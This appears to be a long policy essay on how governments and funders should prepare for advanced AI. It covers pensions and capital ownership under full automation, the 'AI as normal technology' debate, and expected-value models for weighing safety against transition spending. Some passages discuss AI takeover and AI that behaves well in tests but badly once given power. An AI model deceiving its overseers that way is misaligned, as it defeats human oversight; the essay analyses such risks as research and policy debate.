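Trammell and Ho raise a different objection. Developed countries already make large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. They think nothing in principle prevents such payments from continuing forever. A rich citizen who cheats on taxes today faces punishment from a legal system that other rich citizens help fund, and they keep funding it because they would be punished too if they stopped. The owners of AI could hold one another to a similar arrangement.

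How reassuring this is depends on why countries pay pensions. One explanation is that old people vote. If that were the main reason, democracies should spend more on pensions than non-democracies. But *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) found that democracies spend, if anything, a slightly smaller share of GDP on them than non-democracies with similar economies and populations. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), by the same economists, compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and also failed to find the differences in redistribution that theories of voting predict.

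Pensioners' votes may still matter, since votes might protect pensions in a democracy while fear of revolt protects them in a dictatorship. Mulligan and colleagues also found that both kinds of government were equally likely to have benefit formulas that encourage people to retire. One purpose of pensions may therefore be to move older workers out of jobs, and that purpose would disappear if the jobs did.

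After full automation, nearly every voter would depend on public payments, so an enormous majority would support them. But it would be hard to make a government honour their vote. Today, a government that ignored an election would still need the cooperation of the millions of working people who collect taxes, staff the courts and serve in the army.

Another explanation is that workers expect to grow old and draw a pension themselves. In a pay-as-you-go scheme with a contribution rate of 15 percent and a pension of 45 percent of the average wage, someone who contributes for forty years pays in six years' wages and, ignoring growth, gets it back in a little over thirteen years of retirement. The owner of a chain of data centres would get almost nothing back from a capital tax that paid for everyone else's pension, and an AI would never retire. This motive would therefore disappear under full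 automation unless most people owned some of the capital.

Norms are probably more durable. Across Europe, people of all social groups tend to see the old as the most deserving of help, ahead of the unemployed and immigrants. They judge claimants partly by whether the hardship is beyond the claimant's control and partly by what the claimant has contributed. Someone who lost a job to AI would do well on the first test, but a twenty-five-year-old who had never found work would do badly on the second. Rich countries support people who have never been able to work, though often less generously. In the United States, the main cash benefit for disabled people without a work record pays at most about half the average retirement pension.

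Norms could outlast the need for human labour, but only if the people or AI systems in charge shared them. Pensioners also have children and neighbours who work, pay taxes and serve in the police, and who would object if the payments stopped. Full automation would take that leverage away from almost everyone. Pensions therefore show that a state can support a minority whose labour it doesn't need while most citizens are still useful to it. They are weaker evidence that it would support nearly everyone without needing their labour.

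### Cash, ownership and political power

A basic income would replace lost wages but not the power that came with them, a criticism Whittlestone makes of current proposals. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that dependence would reverse, because governments that now rely on citizens' taxes would be supporting those citizens instead. Redistribution could therefore reduce poverty while giving the state new power over people.

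Even now, cash doesn't seem to make up for everything people lose with their jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why workers displaced by technology drift towards populism even in countries that compensate them with welfare benefits. Part of the answer may be that work also gave them status or a sense of purpose.

Ownership would give people a stronger position. Labour spreads income widely because, as Growiec and colleagues observe, nobody can accumulate brains, whereas one person can own any amount of capital. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. A basic income gives them very little beyond their usual right to vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and receives dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives those votes and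 dividends directly to citizens.

At the far end of the ranking, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a switch to shut it down. This would restore something like the power to strike, but it would be dangerous because the equipment might be critical infrastructure. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to illustrate the principle.

There are two reasons for the state to buy capital for people rather than leave them to buy it with a basic income. First, some people would save too little or invest badly. Second, widespread ownership benefits the public by making it harder for a few very rich people to dominate everyone else. Someone who spent the whole payment each month would still gain from living in a country where others had kept their shares.

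Owning shares might not protect people for long, however. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on enforcement, so people would need both capital and political power to keep either one.

Drago and Laine therefore propose reforms to both. They would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. They also suggest a sovereign wealth fund that holds stakes in highly automated companies and makes a fixed payout to citizens, or a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. They want courts and legislatures to work faster so that they can keep up with a government that uses AI. But they doubt that such institutions would be stable by themselves, so they also want developers to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them,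 to keep human labour valuable for as long as possible.

Whittlestone suggests keeping people in certain jobs, such as those in politics or infrastructure, more to preserve humanity's influence than to benefit the workers. By this reasoning, soldiers and judges would be strong candidates, because their ability to refuse an order protects everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such limits on AI's influence cost, the harder companies and countries will try to get around them. They regard these limits, including progressive taxes on AI revenue, mostly as stopgaps. They would also measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, so that governments could see the shift.

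These aims can conflict with efforts to prevent a sudden catastrophe. Drago and Laine oppose locking down AI companies or placing the most advanced AI under a single authority, because whoever controlled that AI would no longer need anyone else. They would rather spread AI widely and reduce the risks of doing so through alignment research, better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence within a few years would probably see this as reckless, since each additional developer could make a fatal mistake.

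## The case that AI will change society gradually

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want AI to spread widely, but they reject the expectation of a sudden takeoff that makes this look reckless. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, planning for a sudden takeoff rests on a false premise, and AI policy should focus mostly on ordinary institutions such as regulators, labour markets and the press.

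A "normal" technology can still have large effects. Electricity and the internet were normal technologies in this sense, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. The claim is that people and organisations decide what a technology does to society, so the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to AI. This could hold even if AI keeps improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that readers who accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

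### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Suppose invention takes two years, building products takes three, and another fifteen pass before most companies use them well. Even if invention were instantaneous, the whole process would still take eighteen years.

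The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electricity had little effect on measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened the first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

The danger of real-world mistakes also slows AI's progress. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of improvement required more driving on real roads, where errors can kill people. Organisations also have much unwritten knowledge, which AI may have to learn separately in each one. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on exam results. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on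 the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and lawyers also need judgement, which is much harder to grade.

About 40 percent of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. This seems to count against gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that asking a chatbot an occasional question is not the same as reorganising one's work around it. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the way people are taking up these tools ordinary, "boring even".

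Unlike electricity, AI can help businesses adapt to it, by writing the software they need and advising on how to reorganise. New companies can also build themselves around AI from the start and avoid reorganising. The best argument that change will still be gradual is that some knowledge comes only from trials on people and organisations, as with new drugs, and societies will limit how fast anyone can run such trials. These limits are stricter in hospitals than in insurers' claims departments.

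Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people will keep their jobs. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Truck drivers, for instance, also inspect the truck, secure the load and deal with paperwork, and these tasks are harder to automate than motorway driving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. But slow diffusion doesn't guarantee that there will always be tasks machines can't do. If AI eventually became better than people at checking too, the world would still reach the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe, only later.

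### Why they doubt that AI would take control

People who fear superintelligence usually compare AI with unaided people. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who use it, and they doubt that AI alone would be meaningfully more capable than such people. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

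Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to catch misaligned systems through ordinary caution. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted such a system with an important decision. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that it will behave well in tests and badly once it has power, since such a system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

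*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might show this. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements showed that it would almost certainly miss. But nobody could have treated the risk as zero before those measurements, and they would have been worth making even if they were expensive. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this category and five other parts of the thesis, including slow diffusion and the idea that control is enough without alignment.

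### Resilience and ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. The main alternative, nonproliferation, limits who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They object that nonproliferation depends on one barrier, which a leak or a cheaper way of training models could break, and that it would concentrate AI in a few companies. Resilience involves placing defences where attacks arrive, for example by using email filters to catch AI-written scams and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

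The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues from history that governments can overreact to technologies with both good and bad uses. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. These cases are less relevant to misalignment, because nobody feared that encryption software would pursue its own goals.

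Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger safety nets and compensation for people who lose out from automation, and they suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality and job losses in particular occupations matter far more than catastrophic risks. But they expect people to go on working, so they give governments no reason to prepare for a time when there are no wages to tax. The future they describe is closer to the modest budget gap that Bastani and colleagues estimate for Europe.

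Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to use estimates of the probability of catastrophe to weigh these aims. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable record or precise model for an AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, under a wide range of assumptions. Safety nets and whistleblower protections probably meet this standard.

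Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still cautiously recommend them as a way to keep power from concentrating. This recommendation makes sense only if superintelligence is fairly unlikely in the near future, so they are relying on a probability too, without putting a number on it.

### Objections to AGI as the starting point

AlgorithmWatch reaches similar priorities because it is concerned about rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that many people treat AGI as inevitable. They say the public then debates how to align it, when citizens should be asking which AI systems they want and who should develop them. This is a fair criticism of some company heads, but not of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

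They also accuse longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, of false precision. In their view, even a 1 percent risk seems to outweigh every present concern when multiplied by countless future generations, yet that figure is only an expert's opinion. But the risk is large even without counting future generations, because a 1 percent chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The complaint about expert opinion is harder to answer, but it applies equally to forecasts that AI will spread slowly.

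They also object that this kind of arithmetic favours harms that are easy to count. Violations of people's dignity can't be added up as deaths can, and many people believe that benefits elsewhere cannot make up for them. Like Hazra and colleagues, they think gradual harms could end in catastrophe, in their case because human rights violations erode democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misalignment, but they don't estimate the likelihood of any step.

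In practice, they want assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, research on chatbots and election misinformation, and investigations into the effects of data centres and the treatment of workers who train AI. They don't mention pensions or taxes. So even someone who agrees that ordinary institutions should come first might put no effort into public finance.

Milton Mueller, a public policy scholar at Georgia Tech, goes further. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people. Whether AGI is an illusion may matter less for policy than it seems, because a government could consider "general intelligence" hopelessly vague and still worry about a system that can find flaws in the software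 that runs a power grid.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's AI debates to 1990s science fiction, which imagined machines rapidly improving from human-level to superhuman intelligence. They think it is a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. But I. J. Good had described the same feedback loop in 1965, and an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Evidence about what AI can do and what it has changed is a better test.

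### How fast things were moving in late 2026

AI capabilities have risen extremely fast. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

AI is also getting better at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the figure would reach about 37 after another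 year. However, the trend is less than a year old, and running experiments efficiently is only one part of research.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report less impressive results in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers they wrote. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and tasks where it isn't. The Riemann proof fits this pattern, because a computer can check every line. *TasteVal* fits it less well, since choosing a good experiment takes some of the judgement that they think AI lacks. The *TasteVal* result is still compatible with the rejections, because an agent could be good at choosing the next experiment and unable to produce a paper worth publishing.

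The effects on the economy have been much smaller. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. A simple formula shows how a large gain in one step can produce a small gain overall. If a step takes a fraction s of the total time and AI makes it k times as fast, output rises by a factor of

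1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed to release a program. Raising coding speed by 180 percent would then increase releases by 30 percent, and even instantaneous coding would increase them by only 56 percent. But if AI also halved the time that all the other steps take, releases would more than double. These figures are only illustrative, because programmers who write more code aren't necessarily finishing the same work faster.

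The labour market also looked normal, at least in the spring. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) largely accepted the economic part of the thesis that AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he relied on average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Imas had much the same impression in June.

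These figures are strong evidence against the idea that each jump in capability quickly puts large numbers of people out of work, but they can't show how long the delay between new capabilities and job losses will last. If companies need five years to reorganise around a new tool, today's employment figures mostly reflect the tools of 2021. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that organisations adapt slowly but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

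### What slow adoption does not prevent

A long economic transition would give governments time to adjust taxes and pensions, but not necessarily to deal with dangerous uses of AI. Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Thompson thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, partly because models develop abilities that their developers did not foresee.

Kapoor and Narayanan agree that their argument about jobs does not cover misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to change its habits. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They expect defenders to do well if they prepare, since defenders can inspect their own systems more closely than an outsider can. But schools, hospitals and power grids often have weak defences, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best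 ones. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has so far done little to build resilience. AI has also improved fastest at tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a computer.

Misalignment inside an AI company is a bigger problem for the thesis that change will be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deploying it, so faster invention would not matter much by itself. But a company that uses AI to do its own research has already deployed it. It doesn't need to persuade customers to adopt the technology, and its staff are probably quicker than anyone to change how they work. The time and computing power needed to train new models would still slow the process, but these limits have little to do with how fast hospitals or insurers adapt. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers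 might or might not arrive within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it leaves another gap, because Kulveit and colleagues' fear of a permanent loss of influence depends heavily on the automation of armies and police. A government could automate both while most offices still worked much as they do today.

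Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about ruling out fast takeoff. In 2025 they rejected it and thought it more likely that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually. In July 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself in a loop, makes the future unlike the past. He still does not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation that will study how institutions should adapt and look for early signs of recursive self-improvement. It plans to test AI agents repeatedly on long, messy tasks, including AI research. Such tests could give governments some warning, provided that AI companies let outsiders test their most capable models before release.

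## How to divide effort between the two

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, while others put it above 90 percent. That disagreement matters less than one might expect to how a funder or a legislature should divide its effort between safety and transition policy, because the answer also depends on how much good another year of each kind of work would do.

### A simple model

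MacAskill and Assadi's formula leads to a simple rule for dividing effort. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, and V the value of the future if people avoid one. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, the expected value of the future is

(1 − p) × V

Suppose a funder can pay for one more year of somebody's work. In safety, that year would lower p by a small amount Δp. In transition policy, it would raise V by a small fraction g. The year does more good in transition policy if

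g > Δp / (1 − p)

Suppose the year of safety work would cut the risk by one in a million. If p is 10 percent, the year of transition work has to raise V by 1.11 millionths to do as much good. If p is 90 percent, it has to raise V by 10 millionths, because there is only a one in ten chance that anybody will be around to benefit. Transition work therefore has to achieve nine times as much to satisfy someone who expects a catastrophe as someone who thinks one unlikely. Estimates of what a year's work achieves could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is much larger than this ninefold difference, so the possibility that AI will kill everyone does little on its own to settle how to divide effort.

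The probability matters more if safety work achieves more when the risk is high. If a year's work removed a fixed proportion of the risk, the bar would be 81 times as high at a risk of 90 percent as at 10 percent. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves some of its computing power from customers to safety research during an 18-month takeoff. If the risk would otherwise be 25 percent, this cuts it to 14 percent, and transition policy would have to raise V by 15 percent to do as much good. If the risk would otherwise be 75 percent, the same sacrifice by customers cuts it to 51 percent, and transition policy would have to nearly double V. Gan assumes the two starting risks, so these results are illustrations, not forecasts.

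### Diminishing returns

The first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects. People often assume that progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so that each doubling of effort achieves the same amount. Under that assumption, one more person does ten times as much good in a field of 100 people as in an otherwise similar field of 1,000.

On this assumption, each field should get effort in proportion to what doubling the work in it would achieve. Suppose p is 10 percent, doubling safety work would cut it by one percentage point, and doubling transition work would raise V by 0.2 percent. The cut in risk is worth as much as a 1.11 percent rise in V, so about 85 percent of all effort should go to safety and 15 percent to transition policy.

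A funder who wants 15 percent of the field to work on transition policy has to consider how many people already work on each area. If 1,000 people work on safety and 500 on transition policy, a funder with money for 300 more should hire all of them for safety, because 15 percent of the new total of 1,800 is only 270. If only 50 people work on transition policy, about half of the new posts should go there. In that case the funder can be right to hire pension economists even while believing that safety matters more than five times as much.

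### When a reform changes the risk

Some reforms would change the probability of catastrophe as well as the value of the future. If a reform raises V by a fraction g and also cuts p by d, its benefit, measured as a proportional rise in V, is

g + d / (1 − p)

With p at 10 percent, a reform that raises V by half a millionth falls well short of the 1.11 millionths it needs to match the safety work. But if mass unemployment would make a catastrophe more likely, and the reform therefore also cuts p by 0.6 millionths, its total benefit is equivalent to raising V by 1.17 millionths, and it does slightly more good than the safety work. The reform could also raise p, because a state that depends on dividends from AI companies might be slow to restrict them. If it raised p by 0.6 millionths, the reform would do more harm than good.

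The risk of catastrophe may also be highest in the worlds where the future would be least valuable. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk is 2 percent and the future would reach 19 percent of the best value people could realistically achieve. If it is badly run, the risk is 38 percent and the future would reach only 1 percent of that value. On average, the risk is 20 percent and the future reaches 10 percent of that value.

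However, if a safety project does prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that it did so in the badly run world, where most of the risk was. The future it saves therefore has an expected value of only 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the average. Forethought also gives a reason to expect the opposite, that risk is higher where the future would be more valuable. If AI turns out to need very little computing power, a takeover becomes more likely, but people could also do more with the resources they have.

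Tax reform may have a related weakness. A good tax code is most likely to last in a well-run country, which might have adopted one anyway.

### How long the benefits last

Preventing a catastrophe saves the whole future, however long that is, while a reform may help for only a few decades. If every year has the same value, a reform that makes life 5 percent better for 20 years adds 2 percent to the total value of a 50-year future, but only 0.1 percent to that of a 1,000-year future. If the risk of catastrophe, p, is 10 percent, safety work would have to cut it by 1.8 percentage points to match the reform in the 50-year future, but by only 0.09 points in the 1,000-year one.

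Longtermists therefore have little reason to favour transition policy unless its effects last. A gain of 0.1 percent that lasted all 1,000 years would be worth as much as 5 percent for 20 years. Among tax and pension reforms, those that change who owns capital seem most likely to last that long.

Discounting makes the near future count for more. At a typical discount rate of 3 percent a year, the next 20 years make up about 45 percent of the value of even an endless future, and the same reform is worth a little over 2 percent. Two people who agree about what AI will do can therefore still disagree about pensions if only one of them discounts the future.

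### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders often compare causes on three criteria: importance (how much good solving the whole problem would do), neglectedness (how little effort others are making), and tractability (how much of the problem extra effort would solve). Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of the value of extra effort.

Forethought applies these tests to Surviving, its name for the chance of survival (1 − p), and Flourishing, its name for the value of the future (V). Suppose Surviving is at 80 percent and Flourishing is at 10 percent of the best feasible level. Removing a hundredth of the shortfall in Flourishing raises it by 0.9 points, which adds 0.72 points of expected value after multiplying by the 80 percent chance of survival. Removing a hundredth of the risk raises Surviving by 0.2 points, which adds 0.02 points of expected value because the future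 is at 10 percent of its potential. The improvement in Flourishing therefore does 36 times as much good.

Forethought guesses that Flourishing is about 100 times as important as Surviving and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these estimates would make work on Flourishing roughly 100 times as valuable as work on Surviving. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least comparable. That caution seems right, since Forethought is least certain about tractability.

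Even so, a case for Flourishing does not by itself justify work on pension reform. Forethought means problems such as which values developers give to AI and who owns space. It expects these to stay neglected because hardly anyone cares how people will use distant galaxies. Pensions would not stay neglected, because millions of voters would demand action if the money ran out.

A crowded field can still contain neglected problems. Many people work to prevent autocracy, but Forethought says very few work on preventing military coups that use AI. Similarly, finance ministries and universities employ many pension specialists, but few of them study how to pay pensions once wages have shrunk. Transition policy therefore looks more neglected if one counts only those few than if one counts all pension specialists.

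Tractability probably varies less than the other two. If doubling the effort on a typical problem solves a tenth of it, doubling the effort on a problem ten times less tractable solves a hundredth. Solving a tenth of that harder problem would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would solve all of it, and somebody would probably have done so already. Forethought concludes that most problems that seem at all tractable differ in tractability by a factor of about 100 at most.

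Safety has an advantage because a foundation can pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, whereas a legislature has to pass a new tax. But governments have changed taxes and contribution rates many times and can see the results within a few years. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so nobody knows how much research it would take.

### How much safety is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least as large.

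US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, paying for complete safety would justify about 5 percent of GDP a year. But money might not buy complete safety, so Jones also models how the risk responds to spending:

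risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the part of that risk that money can remove, x is spending, and α measures how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Because of the exponential, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

In the main scenario, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or more than a year and a half of GDP in total, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This level of spending follows from the ordinary value that agencies put on a life, even though Jones counts only people alive today.

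The weak point is that nobody has measured how much risk money can remove. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, the best policy is to spend 7.2 percent of GDP a year, but if it would remove only 10 percent, the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones therefore runs ten million simulations with different assumptions about effectiveness, the size of the risk and the value of life. The best policy is to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65 percent of the simulations and nothing in 33 percent. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year.

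One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to grant in 2026 for all catastrophic risks. Unless spending on safety is very ineffective, the country spends far too little on it. But the model compares spending on safety with private consumption, not with tax reform. If Americans spent 1 percent of GDP on safety, the rest would still be enough to fund all the country's pension economists.

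### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner study a benevolent planner who decides whether to let AI take over the economy. Without a takeover, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, it grows by 30 percent, unless the AI turns out to be misaligned and everyone dies at once. Let W₀ be the total welfare of people without a takeover and W₁ their welfare if a takeover goes well. The highest risk the planner should accept is

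1 − W₀ / W₁

In the main scenario, the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year and would accept a risk of 0.28 percent. This figure depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which Growiec and Prettner measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. They set it at 1.5, in line with most studies of individuals. At 1, the planner would accept a risk of 45 percent, and at 2, only about 0.001 percent. If the coefficient is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit regardless of wealth, so people who are already near that limit have little to gain from faster growth.

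How near people are to the ceiling depends on another assumption. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive, which puts them within half a percent of the ceiling. That multiple is hard to believe. For someone who spends $40,000 a year and could survive on $800, the multiple would be 50, and the same formula would then give an acceptable risk of about 9 percent. That is about thirty times the published figure but still below the 10 to 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

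Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Here they set risk aversion at 1, which lowers the estimates. To remove a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever. With the smaller multiple of 50, the lowest of these estimates falls from about 12 percent to about 5 percent.

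Growiec and Prettner link these 1 percent risks to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of AI doom below 0.01 percent, and conclude that even an optimist like him should be willing to pay a great deal. But the risks apply only if AI takes over, and their illustration of LeCun's view puts the chance of that at 0.5 percent. Before anyone knows whether AI will take over, removing the risk is worth only about 0.1 percent of consumption, which is still tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide.

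These sums are what complete safety would be worth, without accounting for whether research can achieve it. Jones accounts for that, so the figure of 1 percent of GDP is a better guide to how much governments should spend.

### Why money is only part of the answer

A government can fund both aims by taxing or borrowing a little more, but it can't create more legislative time. If Congress has room for one major AI bill in a session, members have to choose between, say, compulsory testing of AI models and payroll tax reform. They can't work out which bill would achieve more just from knowing that safety is worth several percent of GDP, because a bill that would barely lower the risk is a poor use of the session no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

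Expertise also grows slowly. If funders offered ten times as much for alignment research next year, they would mostly be bidding for the same researchers, and salaries would rise much faster than the amount of good research. Over a decade, higher pay would attract more people, who would have time to train, so money is a better substitute for expertise if transformative AI is far off.

Computing power may be the scarce resource inside AI companies. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in research on more capable models, 45 percent in serving customers and 5 percent in safety research. Shifting computing power from customers to safety reduces services immediately. Shifting it from capability research delays better models, and also delays the day when the company can turn its research computers over to customers. Safety work does the most good early, because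 what researchers learn reduces every later danger. Pension economists use almost none of this computing power, so safety research competes for it with customers and capability research, and hardly at all with transition policy.

### People and funding

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from around 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The total number of people working on AI safety is probably higher, since many academics and Chinese researchers work on it outside these organisations.

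Funding is growing faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders that gave more than $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and the 2026 total includes Coefficient Giving's spending on biosecurity. The same funders have about 140 staff working on AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026. This fits Watney's view that philanthropy lacks good grantmakers more than it lacks money.

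The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is an extreme case. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025 percent of what it owned at the end of that year. The foundation can't sell such a large stake quickly, but it could give away more. By Manifund's count, only three people have publicly named roles in the foundation's AI resilience programme, which includes the safety of AI models.

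Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for transition policy, and it would be hard to decide whom to include. An actuary who forecasts Social Security's finances has most of the skills to plan for an economy with few wages, but may never have been asked to. Few specialists seem to study such an economy, perhaps closer to the 50 people in the earlier example than to the 500. If so, adding a few more could be very valuable, even to a funder who cares mainly about catastrophe.

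Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation is developing a programme on the economic transition, separate from its first three priorities of life sciences, AI resilience and civil society. If the programme gave away a thousandth of the foundation's holdings each year, it would spend $167 million a year, and other funders would have less reason to pay for the same work.

### Whether to save for retirement

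Individuals face a similar choice when they decide how much to save for a pension. Some people who expect transformative AI soon see little point in saving for the time after it. AI might kill everyone, a war might destroy what they own, or whoever is in charge might ignore old property claims. If things go well, everyone will be rich and savings might hardly matter. Someone who owns half a planet can live about as well as someone who owns a whole one, but a person who saves half their pay today may spend years in a cheap flat.

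Others say that people should plan only for the futures in which savings matter. This is good advice about what to invest in. If a catastrophe would make shares and bonds equally worthless, the trustees of a pension fund can ignore its probability when choosing between them.

It is bad advice about how much to save, because money that people spend today gives them something in every future, including the ones that end badly. Suppose someone's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, and this person would save half of his or her income if the savings were certain to be useful. If q is the probability that they will be useful, the best share of income to save is

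q / (1 + q)

This comes to 41 percent of income if the chance that savings will be useful is 70 percent, and 29 percent of income if the chance is 40 percent. So a person who thinks savings will probably be useless should still save more than half as much as before. The need for money during the transition, which Alexander stresses, strengthens the case for saving.

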